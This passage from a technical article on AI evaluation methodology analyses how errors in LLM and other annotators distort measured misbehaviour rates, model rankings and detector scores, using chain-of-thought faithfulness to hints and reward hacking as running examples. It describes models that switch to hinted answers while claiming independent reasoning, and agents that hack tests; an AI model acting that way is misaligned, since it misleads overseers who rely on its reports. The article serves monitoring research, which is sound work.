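- Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used to assess whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

The disagreement between the pipeline and Sonnet 4 varied greatly with the kind of hint:

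| Kind of hint | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet 4 | Faithful only for the pipeline | Faithful only for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
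| Grader (information about the grading) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

The table leaves out the keyword rule because Young's figures for it are inconsistent. The rates for each kind of hint imply an overall rate of about 81.9%, but Young reports 74.4%.

The ranking of the models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth, at 71.9%, to third, at 81.0%. Each of these rates comes from about 1,000 traces or more, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal. Two informative classifiers that measured the same concept, each with constant error rates across models, would rank the models in the same order. Therefore, either at least one classifier's error rates varied across models (differential error) or the two classifiers measured different things.

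Young favours the second explanation. A typical disputed trace contains a mention that a professor suggested B, followed by a claim that the model's own analysis also led to B. The keyword rule, and therefore the pipeline, counts the mention as an acknowledgement. Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the trace gives the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer. Both readings are defensible. In all of these runs, the model had switched to the hinted answer, so the claim that it reached B independently is doubtful, but the evaluator still has to decide whether a mention is enough to count as an acknowledgement.

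The split of 883 to 2 rules out random noise that affects both classifiers equally, but Sonnet 4 could have produced it either by using a different definition from the pipeline's or by using the same definition and missing many acknowledgements. Human reviewers could test this by labelling a sample of the 883 traces twice, once for whether the reasoning mentions the hint and once for whether it presents the hint as a reason. If most of the traces mention the hint without relying on it, both classifiers were right under their own definitions, and the disagreement is not noise. Young had no human labels, so we can't yet tell which explanation is correct.

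Young recommends reporting a range, here 69.7% to 82.6%. The range shows how much the result depends on the classifier, but it isn't a confidence interval. The true share under either definition could lie outside it.

In an ordinary audit, reviewers can look for a mismatch in definitions by writing down their reason whenever they disagree with a label. "It missed the deleted test" describes a mistake, while "it counts failed attempts" describes a different definition. On ordered scales, the size of the errors is another clue. Xu and colleagues link errors of one level to unclear boundaries between levels, and treat larger errors as misunderstandings of the concept. If nearly all errors are one level off in the same direction, the annotator may be using a different threshold.

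Several annotators can depart from the intended definition in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of scoring model both gave lower ratings than human raters and made largely the same mistakes. The study lists several possible causes, including literal reading of the rubric, unstated conventions and shared training, but its data could not distinguish between them.

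### When annotators share errors

Evaluators often run several annotators in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often they make the same ones. For two annotators with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss a true case is

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + c

where c is the covariance of their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures error correlation in this way, subtracting the product of the separate rates from the joint rate among cases with the same true label. Dividing c by the square root of m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂) gives the correlation coefficient phi, which is 1 when two annotators with equal miss rates miss exactly the same cases. The same calculation works for spurious detections.

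Suppose two annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, and the evaluator flags a transcript only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, sensitivity falls to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The rate of spurious detections falls to 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so specificity rises to 0.9991. If all their errors coincide, the second annotator changes nothing. The table shows the results for the 10,000 transcripts of the running example, with the same phi for misses and spurious detections:

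| Phi | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Spurious flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.9991 | 145 | 9 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.993 | 150 | 66 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.987 | 155 | 123 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.970 | 170 | 294 | 37% |

Even moderate correlation between errors removes much of the benefit. At a phi of 0.4, the rule still produces 123 spurious flags, about 14 times as many as with independent errors.

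Annotators can have correlated errors without copying each other or sharing training data, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each of two annotators catches 95% of blatant hacks and 45% of subtle ones, and 80% of the hacks are blatant. Each annotator then misses 15% of all hacks, so if their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same hack 2.25% of the time. But if their errors are independent only within each type, both miss 6.25% of all hacks, and the correlation between their misses (phi) is 0.31.

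Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain most of the correlation in practice. Kohli had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the true label. The average phi between two models' errors was 0.39, but it fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent. Human disagreement may be an imperfect measure of how difficult a pair is for a language model, so this test could understate the role of difficulty.

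A unanimous vote is less convincing when models share errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Kohli summarises the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi), which is 2.2 for these nine models.

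Using more accurate models may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

Evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. Kohli found only a small difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among leading models. Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open-weight models. Adding five of these smaller models to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of judges from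 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of just the three leading models from different developers reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

None of these experiments involved rare misbehaviour, so an evaluator should measure the correlation on the behaviour in question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, but this doesn't work for yes-or-no labels because two wrong labels always match. A simpler check is to review transcripts that both annotators flagged. In the example above, about 6 of every 100 such transcripts would be false positives if errors were independent, 44 if phi were 0.4, and 63 if all errors coincided.

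Cases that both annotators missed are much harder to find. Of the more than 9,000 transcripts that neither annotator flagged, only 4 or 5 would be true cases if the annotators' errors were independent, and 30 if they all coincided. Either way, a random sample of 400 of these transcripts would usually contain at most one true case.

In larger panels, an average correlation can hide a group of annotators that make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on response pairs where judges biased by response order had favoured the wrong response. When they reversed 20% of the labels, majority decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An evaluator should look at the correlation for each pair of annotators as well as the average.

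The votes on one transcript also shouldn't count as separate observations in a significance test. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs from one part of their data, with ten votes on each pair. Treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each response pair counted once.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

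Latent-class models, such as those fitted to the campylobacter tests, estimate annotators' error rates from their pattern of agreement, without human labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops such a method for patient records.

The simplest version assumes that each transcript either shows the behaviour or doesn't, that each annotator's errors are class-conditional, and that different annotators' errors are independent given the true label. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the resulting formula for three medical tests. If π is the base rate, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sensitivities and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the rates of spurious detection, then

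P(all three flag) = π × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

For an annotator that does not flag the transcript, 1 − s replaces s and 1 − f replaces f. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of flags, and the method searches for the values that make the observed frequencies of these patterns most likely.

The Dawid-Skene method usually starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* implements it this way. The first step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that each transcript shows the behaviour. With three annotators like the one in the running example, a transcript that two of them flag has a 72% chance of showing it. The second step recalculates each annotator's error rates, counting that transcript as 0.72 of a case with the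 behaviour and 0.28 of a case without it. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating error rates from a single set of transcripts requires at least three annotators. Three annotators can label a transcript in eight ways, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. The evaluator also has to assume that the annotators are better than chance, because swapping "present" and "absent" throughout would fit the data equally well.

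Two annotators can be enough to estimate error rates if there are two groups of transcripts. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of infection tests in sheep and goats, lists three conditions: the base rates must differ between the groups, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors must be independent. If the groups are transcripts from two models, this approach assumes there is no differential error.

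Shared errors break the method because it treats agreement as evidence of the true label. Suppose three annotators each have the usual sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.97, and their misses are independent. But all three wrongly flag the same 196 transcripts, perhaps because the agent edited a test file for a legitimate reason. Each also wrongly flags a random 1% of the other transcripts without the behaviour. Fitting the model to the expected frequencies gives these estimates:

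| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The model counts nearly all of the 196 shared mistakes as true cases, so it estimates almost double the true base rate and makes every annotator look better than it is. More transcripts would not help. Checking the model's fit would not help either, because these wrong estimates exactly reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, also reports difficulties in using tests of fit to detect violations of the independence assumption.

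More elaborate models allow some dependence between annotators. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, evaluate models with extra terms for pairs of tests whose results are related. With three annotators, there are no degrees of freedom left to estimate these terms, so the evaluator needs more annotators or outside information. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones depend on each other. This is difficult with language models because it is often unclear why they make the same mistake.

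Kohli also tested whether Dawid and Skene's method improved on a simple majority vote of the nine models. The method was slightly less accurate on the main set of sentence pairs (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on a different reasoning task (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy made almost no difference. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that a weighted majority vote is the best possible rule when errors are independent, but may not be when they are dependent.

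The method would be especially unreliable for Young's three classifiers. The pipeline contains the keyword rule, so it repeats every false match the rule makes. If the classifiers use different definitions, the model would still estimate a single "true" label, which might match neither "mentions the hint" nor "relies on the hint".

A few human labels can expose errors that the latent-class model can't detect. In the example with 196 shared mistakes, all three annotators flag about 319 transcripts, and the model classifies nearly all of them as true cases. A reviewer who checked 50 of them at random would find about 31 without the behaviour.

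## How label errors change a measured behaviour rate

If an annotator's chance of error depends almost entirely on the true label, one sensitivity and one specificity are enough to describe its errors. These two values and the true behaviour rate determine the measured rate on average.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Every flag is either a true case that the annotator caught or a spurious detection. If π is the true rate, then

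expected reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π turns this into a straight line:

expected reported rate = J × π + (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives this relation for language models that judge answers, and Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, use it for diagnosis codes. For the running example, the relation gives a measured rate of 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.0464, which matches the 4.64% found by counting flags.

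The expected reported rate rises in a straight line from 3%, for a model that never shows the behaviour, to 85%, for a model that always does. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is, notes that the expected reported rate must lie between these two limits. A very low reported rate is therefore evidence of high specificity. For example, Sharma and colleagues report a rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential, which implies a specificity of at least 99.9% but isn't evidence that their annotator caught most of the severe cases.

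Missed cases and spurious detections cancel when they are equally numerous, which happens when the true rate is

π = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

In the running example, this is 0.03 / 0.18, or 16.7%. The table shows what the annotator would report on 10,000 transcripts at different true rates.

| True rate | Missed cases | Spurious detections | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
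| 0% | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 2% | 30 | 294 | 4.6% |
| 16.7% | 250 | 250 | 16.7% |
| 60% | 900 | 120 | 52.2% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 0 | 85.0% |

When the true rate is 16.7%, the reported rate is exactly right even though 500 labels are wrong, because the false positives and false negatives cancel out. At lower true rates, the annotator has fewer true cases to miss and more other transcripts to flag by mistake, so it overstates the rate. It understates the rate when the true rate is above 16.7%. An evaluator who used this annotator on both ordinary traffic (2%) and a test designed to provoke the behaviour (60%) would overstate the first rate and understate the second.

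The zero-bias point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. An annotator with both error rates halved would still have a zero-bias point of 16.7%. At every other true rate, its bias would be half as large and in the same direction.

### Why specificity matters more for rare behaviours

In the formula, a change in sensitivity changes the reported rate by π times as much, and a change in specificity changes it by (1 − π) times as much in the opposite direction. At a base rate of 2%, these factors are 0.02 and 0.98, so a one-percentage-point change in specificity moves the reported rate 49 times as much as the same change in sensitivity. Among 10,000 transcripts, raising sensitivity by one point adds 2 flags, and raising specificity by one point removes 98.

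As the behaviour becomes more common, sensitivity comes to matter more than specificity. The two matter equally at a base rate of 50%, and sensitivity matters nine times as much at a base rate of 90%. *When Bayes goes bad* illustrates the same reversal with nine simulated true rates between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Reducing one type of label error can make the estimate worse. If the annotator in the running example caught every true case and its specificity stayed the same, the reported rate would rise from 4.64% to 4.94%, further from the true 2%. Raising specificity from 0.97 to 0.98 instead would lower the reported rate to 3.66%.

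Specificity also needs a much more precise estimate than sensitivity does. In the stratified audit described earlier, the interval for sensitivity was 0.61 to 0.98, and the interval for specificity was about 0.966 to 0.975. The sensitivity interval is about 40 times as wide, but at a base rate of 2%, moving from one end to the other changes the expected reported rate by only 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for specificity.

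### Choosing a threshold

Many annotators produce a score or a severity rating, and the evaluator decides how high it must be to count as a flag. A stricter threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for a language model they had trained to find discussions of patients' treatment goals in clinical notes. They compared its output with human labels on 2,480 notes. After weighting, about 12.2% of the notes contained such a discussion. The last three columns apply the formula above to their sensitivities and specificities.

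| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported if true rate is 2% | If 12.2% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70.1% | 98.1% | 0.68 | 3.3% | 10.2% | 42.8% |
| Middle | 79.9% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 7.0% | 14.6% | 50.1% |
| Loose | 89.7% | 88.1% | 0.78 | 13.5% | 21.4% | 58.6% |

The strict threshold gives the estimate closest to the true rate when that rate is 2% or 12.2%, and the loose threshold does when it is 60%. The loose threshold has the highest J, so an evaluator who chose a threshold by J and reported the flagged share as the behaviour rate would get the least accurate of the three estimates for a rare behaviour.

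At a true rate of 2%, the errors cancel only if the spurious detection rate is 1/49 of the miss rate. Suppose a stricter threshold gives the annotator in the running example a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995. The annotator then flags 140 true cases and 49 others, for a reported rate of 1.89%.

The strict threshold gives a more accurate rate but misses 60 cases instead of 30. The extra misses matter to someone who wants to study the incidents or find the most serious one, though they may not matter to someone who only wants the rate. The near-perfect rate also depends on the behaviour being rare. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would be 14.4% with the strict threshold and 19.4% with the original one.

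The evaluator needs a rough idea of the true rate to choose the threshold for flagging the behaviour, but the true rate is what the evaluation is supposed to find. Tuning the threshold until the flagged share matches the human rate on a validation set doesn't solve this, because the threshold will probably be too loose if the behaviour is much more common in that set than in the real data.

An evaluator who plans to correct the reported rate using human labels can accept some bias at this stage and look for a threshold that makes the corrected rate precise. The correction divides by J, which magnifies sampling error, and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) warns that the variance becomes large when J is close to zero. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes several rules for choosing a threshold:

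- MAX chooses the threshold with the highest J.
- X makes the miss rate equal to the spurious detection rate.
- T50 sets sensitivity to about 50%.
- Median Sweep calculates estimates at all thresholds and takes their median.

Without a correction, X would be a poor choice, because when the two error rates are equal, the measured rate is unbiased only if the true rate is 50%. MAX picks the threshold with the highest J, but that threshold is not always the most precise for a rare behaviour, because false positives add noise. For example, with 10,000 transcripts, a true rate of 2% and known error rates, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points at the original threshold and 0.20 at the strict one, even though the original has the higher J.

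If people review every flag and make no mistakes, specificity is 100% and the reported rate is sensitivity times the true rate. In the running example, reviewing the 464 flags would leave 170, a rate of 1.70%. A looser threshold would then add reading time but no false positives. Lee and colleagues used a fairly loose threshold for a clinical trial, with an estimated sensitivity of 92.6% per patient, and had people check the flagged passages. Checking 7,494 passages took 34.3 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 hours or more to read the records without the model.

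### Comparing two models

Suppose model A shows the behaviour in 2% of its transcripts and model B in 4%, and the annotator has the same error rates on both. Unequal error rates need separate treatment. The table compares the original and strict thresholds.

| Metric | True value | Original threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for model A | 2% | 4.64% | 1.89% |
| Rate for model B | 4% | 6.28% | 3.28% |
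| Difference (B − A) | 2 points | 1.64 points | 1.39 points |
| Ratio (B / A) | 2 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Higher rate | B | B | B |

The order stays the same at both thresholds. The difference is again multiplied by J, because the constant term in the formula cancels in the subtraction. J is larger at the original threshold, so that threshold preserves more of the difference.

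The constant term does not cancel in the ratio. At the original threshold, the true cases that the annotator catches make up 1.7% of model A's transcripts and 3.4% of model B's, which is still a ratio of 2. But false positives add about 2.9 percentage points to each rate, which moves the measured ratio towards 1. At the strict threshold they add only about 0.5 points, so the measured ratio stays closer to 2, even though J is lower.

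Label errors can make a percentage reduction look smaller than it is. If a developer halved the behaviour's true rate from 4% to 2%, the rate measured at the original threshold would fall by only 26%. Eliminating the behaviour would reduce the measured rate by only 52%, from 6.28% to 3%.

Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, derive a formula for the reported ratio, which can be rearranged as

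reported ratio − 1 = (true ratio − 1) × k / (1 + k)

where k = π × (L − 1), π is model A's true rate, and L is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). In the running example, L is 28.3 and k is 0.55, so only 35% of the excess over 1 survives. With true rates of 20% and 40%, the same annotator would report a ratio of 1.85. To report at least 1.9 when the true rates are 2% and 4%, it would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

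If specificity is perfect, the ratio is unbiased at any sensitivity. Goldstein and colleagues point this out, as do Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. This is a good reason to have people check the flags when the ratio is the main result.

The odds ratio divides the odds of the behaviour in one model (cases with it over cases without it) by the odds in the other. It behaves almost like the ratio of the two rates when the behaviour is rare, but missed cases distort it more when the behaviour is common. Cappelleri and Chambers use a hypothetical trial with true response rates of 80% and 40%, which give a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and perfect specificity, the ratio would still be 2, but the odds ratio would fall to 4.1.

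They also reanalyse a real drug trial in which 48% of treated patients and 14% of placebo patients counted as responders, a ratio of 3.5. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 raised the ratio to 18.8, while the difference rose only from 34 to 41 percentage points. The corrected ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the corrected placebo rate, is close to zero. With a specificity of 0.88, 12% of patients would be counted as responders even if none had responded, so nearly all the apparent placebo responders could be errors. With one fewer responder among the 115 placebo patients, the corrected ratio would have been about 35.

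### Lost power and bias

Label errors also make a real difference harder to detect. With perfect labels, an evaluator would need about 1,140 transcripts from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 4% at the 5% significance level. With the annotator in the running example, the evaluator would need about 3,010, which is 2.6 times as many. The measured difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.64, which alone multiplies the requirement by 1.5, and the extra noise from false positives multiplies it by a further 1.8. At the strict threshold, about 2,040 transcripts per model would be enough.

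Lee and colleagues made a similar calculation for their trial of 2,512 patients, assuming that about a third of the control group would have a recorded discussion. With perfect labels, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. If the language model supplied the labels alone, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, the difference would have to be 7.6 points for the same chance of detection. Having people check the flagged passages reduced the detectable difference to 5.7 points.

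Equal error rates can raise or lower power. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) proves that more misreporting lowers power if misreporting is unrelated to how people respond to the treatment, but notes that power can otherwise rise or fall. Suppose an annotator misses reward hacking only on tasks where both models always hack. Both reported rates would fall by the same amount, so the difference between them would stay the same. If the behaviour is rare, the estimate of that difference would also be less noisy.

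Collecting more transcripts can restore the lost power, but it does not remove the bias. With 10,000 transcripts from each model, the 95% interval for the ratio at the original threshold would be roughly 1.20 to 1.52. With a million from each, it would be 1.34 to 1.37, although the true ratio is 2. The evaluator could be almost certain that model B misbehaves more often but badly underestimate how much more often.

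Label errors are less of a problem for a significance test of whether the models differ at all. If the models' true rates are equal and the annotator's error rates are the same on both, their expected reported rates are also equal. The test then keeps its intended 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist.

Fang and colleagues associate lost power mainly with random error, and bias that persists in large samples with systematic error. With yes-or-no labels, however, random errors can also cause such bias. An error can only add a flag to a transcript without the behaviour or remove one from a transcript with it. If the true rate were 2%, an annotator that flipped a random 3% of all labels would report a rate of 4.88%.

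### Pass-or-fail limits

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to decide whether a model's rate is below some limit. With a limit of 3%, model A should pass and model B should fail, but both fail at the original threshold. Even a model that never misbehaved would have an expected reported rate of 3% and would exceed the limit about half the time. Above the zero-bias point, label errors can instead make a model pass when it should fail. With a limit of 30%, a model with a true rate of 32% would have an expected reported rate of 29.2% and would usually pass.

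The evaluator can instead convert the limit into a reported rate. A true rate of 3% corresponds to a reported rate of 0.82 × 0.03 + 0.03, or 5.46%, and this converted limit separates the two models correctly. But the conversion requires an accurate estimate of specificity. If specificity were really 0.98, model B would have an expected reported rate of 5.32% and would pass.

Limits on a ratio can fail more badly. Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated trials that compare a new vaccine with an existing one. The new vaccine passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of its infection rate to the existing vaccine's is below 1.25. An AI developer could use the same kind of rule to check that a new model doesn't misbehave much more often than its predecessor. Grint and colleagues set the true ratio at exactly 1.25,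 so the new vaccine should pass in only about 2.5% of trials. The table shows how often it passed at different infection rates with the existing vaccine.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Infection rate 2% | Infection rate 5% | Infection rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 98% | 51.6% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 27.8% |

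Imperfect sensitivity had almost no effect on the risk of a wrong pass, but imperfect specificity made one nearly certain when infections were rare, because false positives pulled the reported ratio towards 1. For example, when sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, true infection rates of 2% and 2.5% are reported as 6.8% and 7.25%, which reduces the ratio from 1.25 to 1.07. The trials at the 2% infection rate already had 32,000 participants, and adding more would make a wrong pass even more likely by narrowing the interval around 1.07.

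A stricter cut-off would help but would not be enough. Grint and colleagues cite a study of South African infants in which raising the cut-off of a tuberculosis test increased its specificity from about 95% to about 98%. In their simulations, the new vaccine still passed in about half the trials at the lowest infection rate when specificity was 98%.

A limit on the difference is easier to adjust for label errors because the evaluator needs to know only J. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, J is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, so a true difference of 0.5 percentage points will be reported as 0.45 points on average, whatever the base rate.

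## How label errors change the score of a detector

A measured rate depends only on the true rate and the annotator's errors. When an evaluator tests a detector against the annotator's labels, the score also depends on the detector's output on the transcripts that the annotator mislabelled.

Suppose detector A catches 180 of the 200 true cases in the running example and raises 200 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 98.0%, and its precision is 180/380, or 47%. An evaluator without true labels would compare the detector's 380 flags with the annotator's 464.

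### Scoring against an imperfect answer key

The simplest assumption is that the detector and the annotator err independently given the true label. For example, the detector is equally likely to miss a true case whether or not the annotator missed it. Detector A then flags 90% of the annotator's 170 correct flags, which is 153, and about 2% of the 294 spurious ones, which is 6. In total, it catches 159 of the 464 transcripts flagged in the answer key, so its apparent sensitivity is 34%.

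The detector was right not to flag 288 of the 305 apparent misses, because the behaviour is absent from them.

To write this as a formula, let p be the precision of the annotator's labels (0.366 here). Let n be their *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged transcripts that really lack the behaviour (9,506 of 9,536, or 0.997). If s is the detector's true sensitivity and f its true false alarm rate, then

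apparent sensitivity = p × s + (1 − p) × f

apparent false alarm rate = (1 − n) × s + n × f

Label errors make any detector that is better than chance look less sensitive and less specific than it is. Here, measured specificity falls only slightly (from 98.0% to 97.7% for detector A) because almost all transcripts labelled negative are free of the behaviour. Measured sensitivity falls a lot because most transcripts labelled positive are also free of it.

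Apparent sensitivity can also rank a worse detector above a better one. Since 63% of the annotator's flags are spurious, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 0.63 points to apparent sensitivity, while raising true sensitivity by one point adds only 0.37. A detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10% is worse than detector A on both measures, but its apparent sensitivity would be higher, at 37%.

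Precision holds up much better. The detector's 380 flags are a group of transcripts with a true rate of 47%, so the formula for a reported rate applies to them:

apparent precision = J × true precision + (1 − specificity of the annotator)

For detector A, this gives 0.82 × 0.474 + 0.03, or 42%. The line always slopes upwards, so a more precise detector still looks more precise on average. As with rates, the annotator's labels make precision look too high when it is below 16.7% and too low when it is above.

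Detector A's apparent F1 is 2 × 159 / (380 + 464), or 0.38, compared with a true F1 of 0.62. Even a perfect detector would have an apparent sensitivity of 37% and an apparent F1 of only 0.51, which is the annotator's F1 against the true labels.

### A simulation with radiology labels

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test image-reading models against labels that a language model extracted from radiology reports. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 10,000 patients, with the disease present in 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of them. They varied the language model's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100% in steps of one percentage point and ran 5,000 trials for each combination.

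A perfect diagnostic model had an apparent sensitivity of about 53% when 10% of patients had the disease and the annotator caught every true case but had a specificity of 90%. Out of 10,000 patients, the annotator would label 1,000 sick patients and 900 healthy ones as positive, while the model would flag only the 1,000 sick patients. The paper's abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but its results section and formula support 90%. At 95%, the apparent sensitivity would be about 69%.

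The drop in apparent sensitivity shrinks as the disease becomes more common. If 30% of patients had the disease, the same annotator would give the perfect model an apparent sensitivity of 81%. If 90% had it, missed cases would become the main problem. An annotator with 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity would then reduce the perfect model's apparent specificity to about 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. When 10% of patients had the disease and the annotator's specificity was below 95%, the model's apparent sensitivity was always below its true sensitivity, however the model's errors overlapped with the annotator's. For example, among 10,000 patients, an annotator with a specificity of 94% that caught every true case would flag 1,540. The model would flag only 1,400, so its apparent sensitivity couldn't exceed 91%.

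By the paper's formula, even an annotator with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity would reduce this model's expected sensitivity from 95% to 88%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise writing annotation prompts that favour specificity when a finding is rare and sensitivity when it is common.

The simulation draws annotator and model errors independently, which Chavoshi and colleagues list as a limitation. Its 5,000 trials show how much the scores vary by chance, but they don't test whether real annotators and models err independently.

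### Why AUC and balanced accuracy keep the order

Many detectors give each transcript a score, and an evaluator can judge the scores without choosing a threshold. The usual metric is AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random transcript with the behaviour scores higher than a random transcript without it, counting ties as half. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores.

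An evaluator who relies on the annotator's labels compares a random flagged transcript with a random unflagged one instead. In the running example, these pairs are of three kinds:

| True labels of the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the flagged transcript scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged one has the behaviour, unflagged one does not | 36.5% | AUC |
| Unflagged one has the behaviour, flagged one does not | 0.2% | 1 − AUC |
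| Both have it, or neither does | 63.3% | 0.5 |

The third row assumes independence again: among transcripts with the same true label, the detector's scores are unrelated to the annotator's flags. Adding up the rows gives

apparent AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (p + n − 1)

The factor p + n − 1 is 0.363 here, so a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would have an apparent AUC of 0.66, and a perfect detector would reach only 0.68. Because the factor is the same for every detector, the detector with the higher true AUC also has the higher expected apparent AUC, as long as the factor is positive.

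Balanced accuracy's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. Subtracting the formula for the apparent false alarm rate from the one for apparent sensitivity gives (p + n − 1) × (s − f), where s − f is the detector's own J, and balanced accuracy is half of J plus 0.5. Detector A's balanced accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.66.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves both results. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives the AUC formula from the definition of AUC and shows how to reverse it.

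This factor depends heavily on the base rate, because p does, whereas the annotator's J is 0.82 at any base rate. The table shows how a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would score under different labels. The strict threshold is the one from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995.

| Labels | Base rate | p | n | Factor | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
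| Original annotator | 2% | 0.37 | 0.997 | 0.363 | 0.66 |
| Original annotator | 20% | 0.88 | 0.963 | 0.839 | 0.88 |
| Strict threshold | 2% | 0.74 | 0.994 | 0.735 | 0.83 |
| Original annotator, people check every flag | 2% | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.95 |

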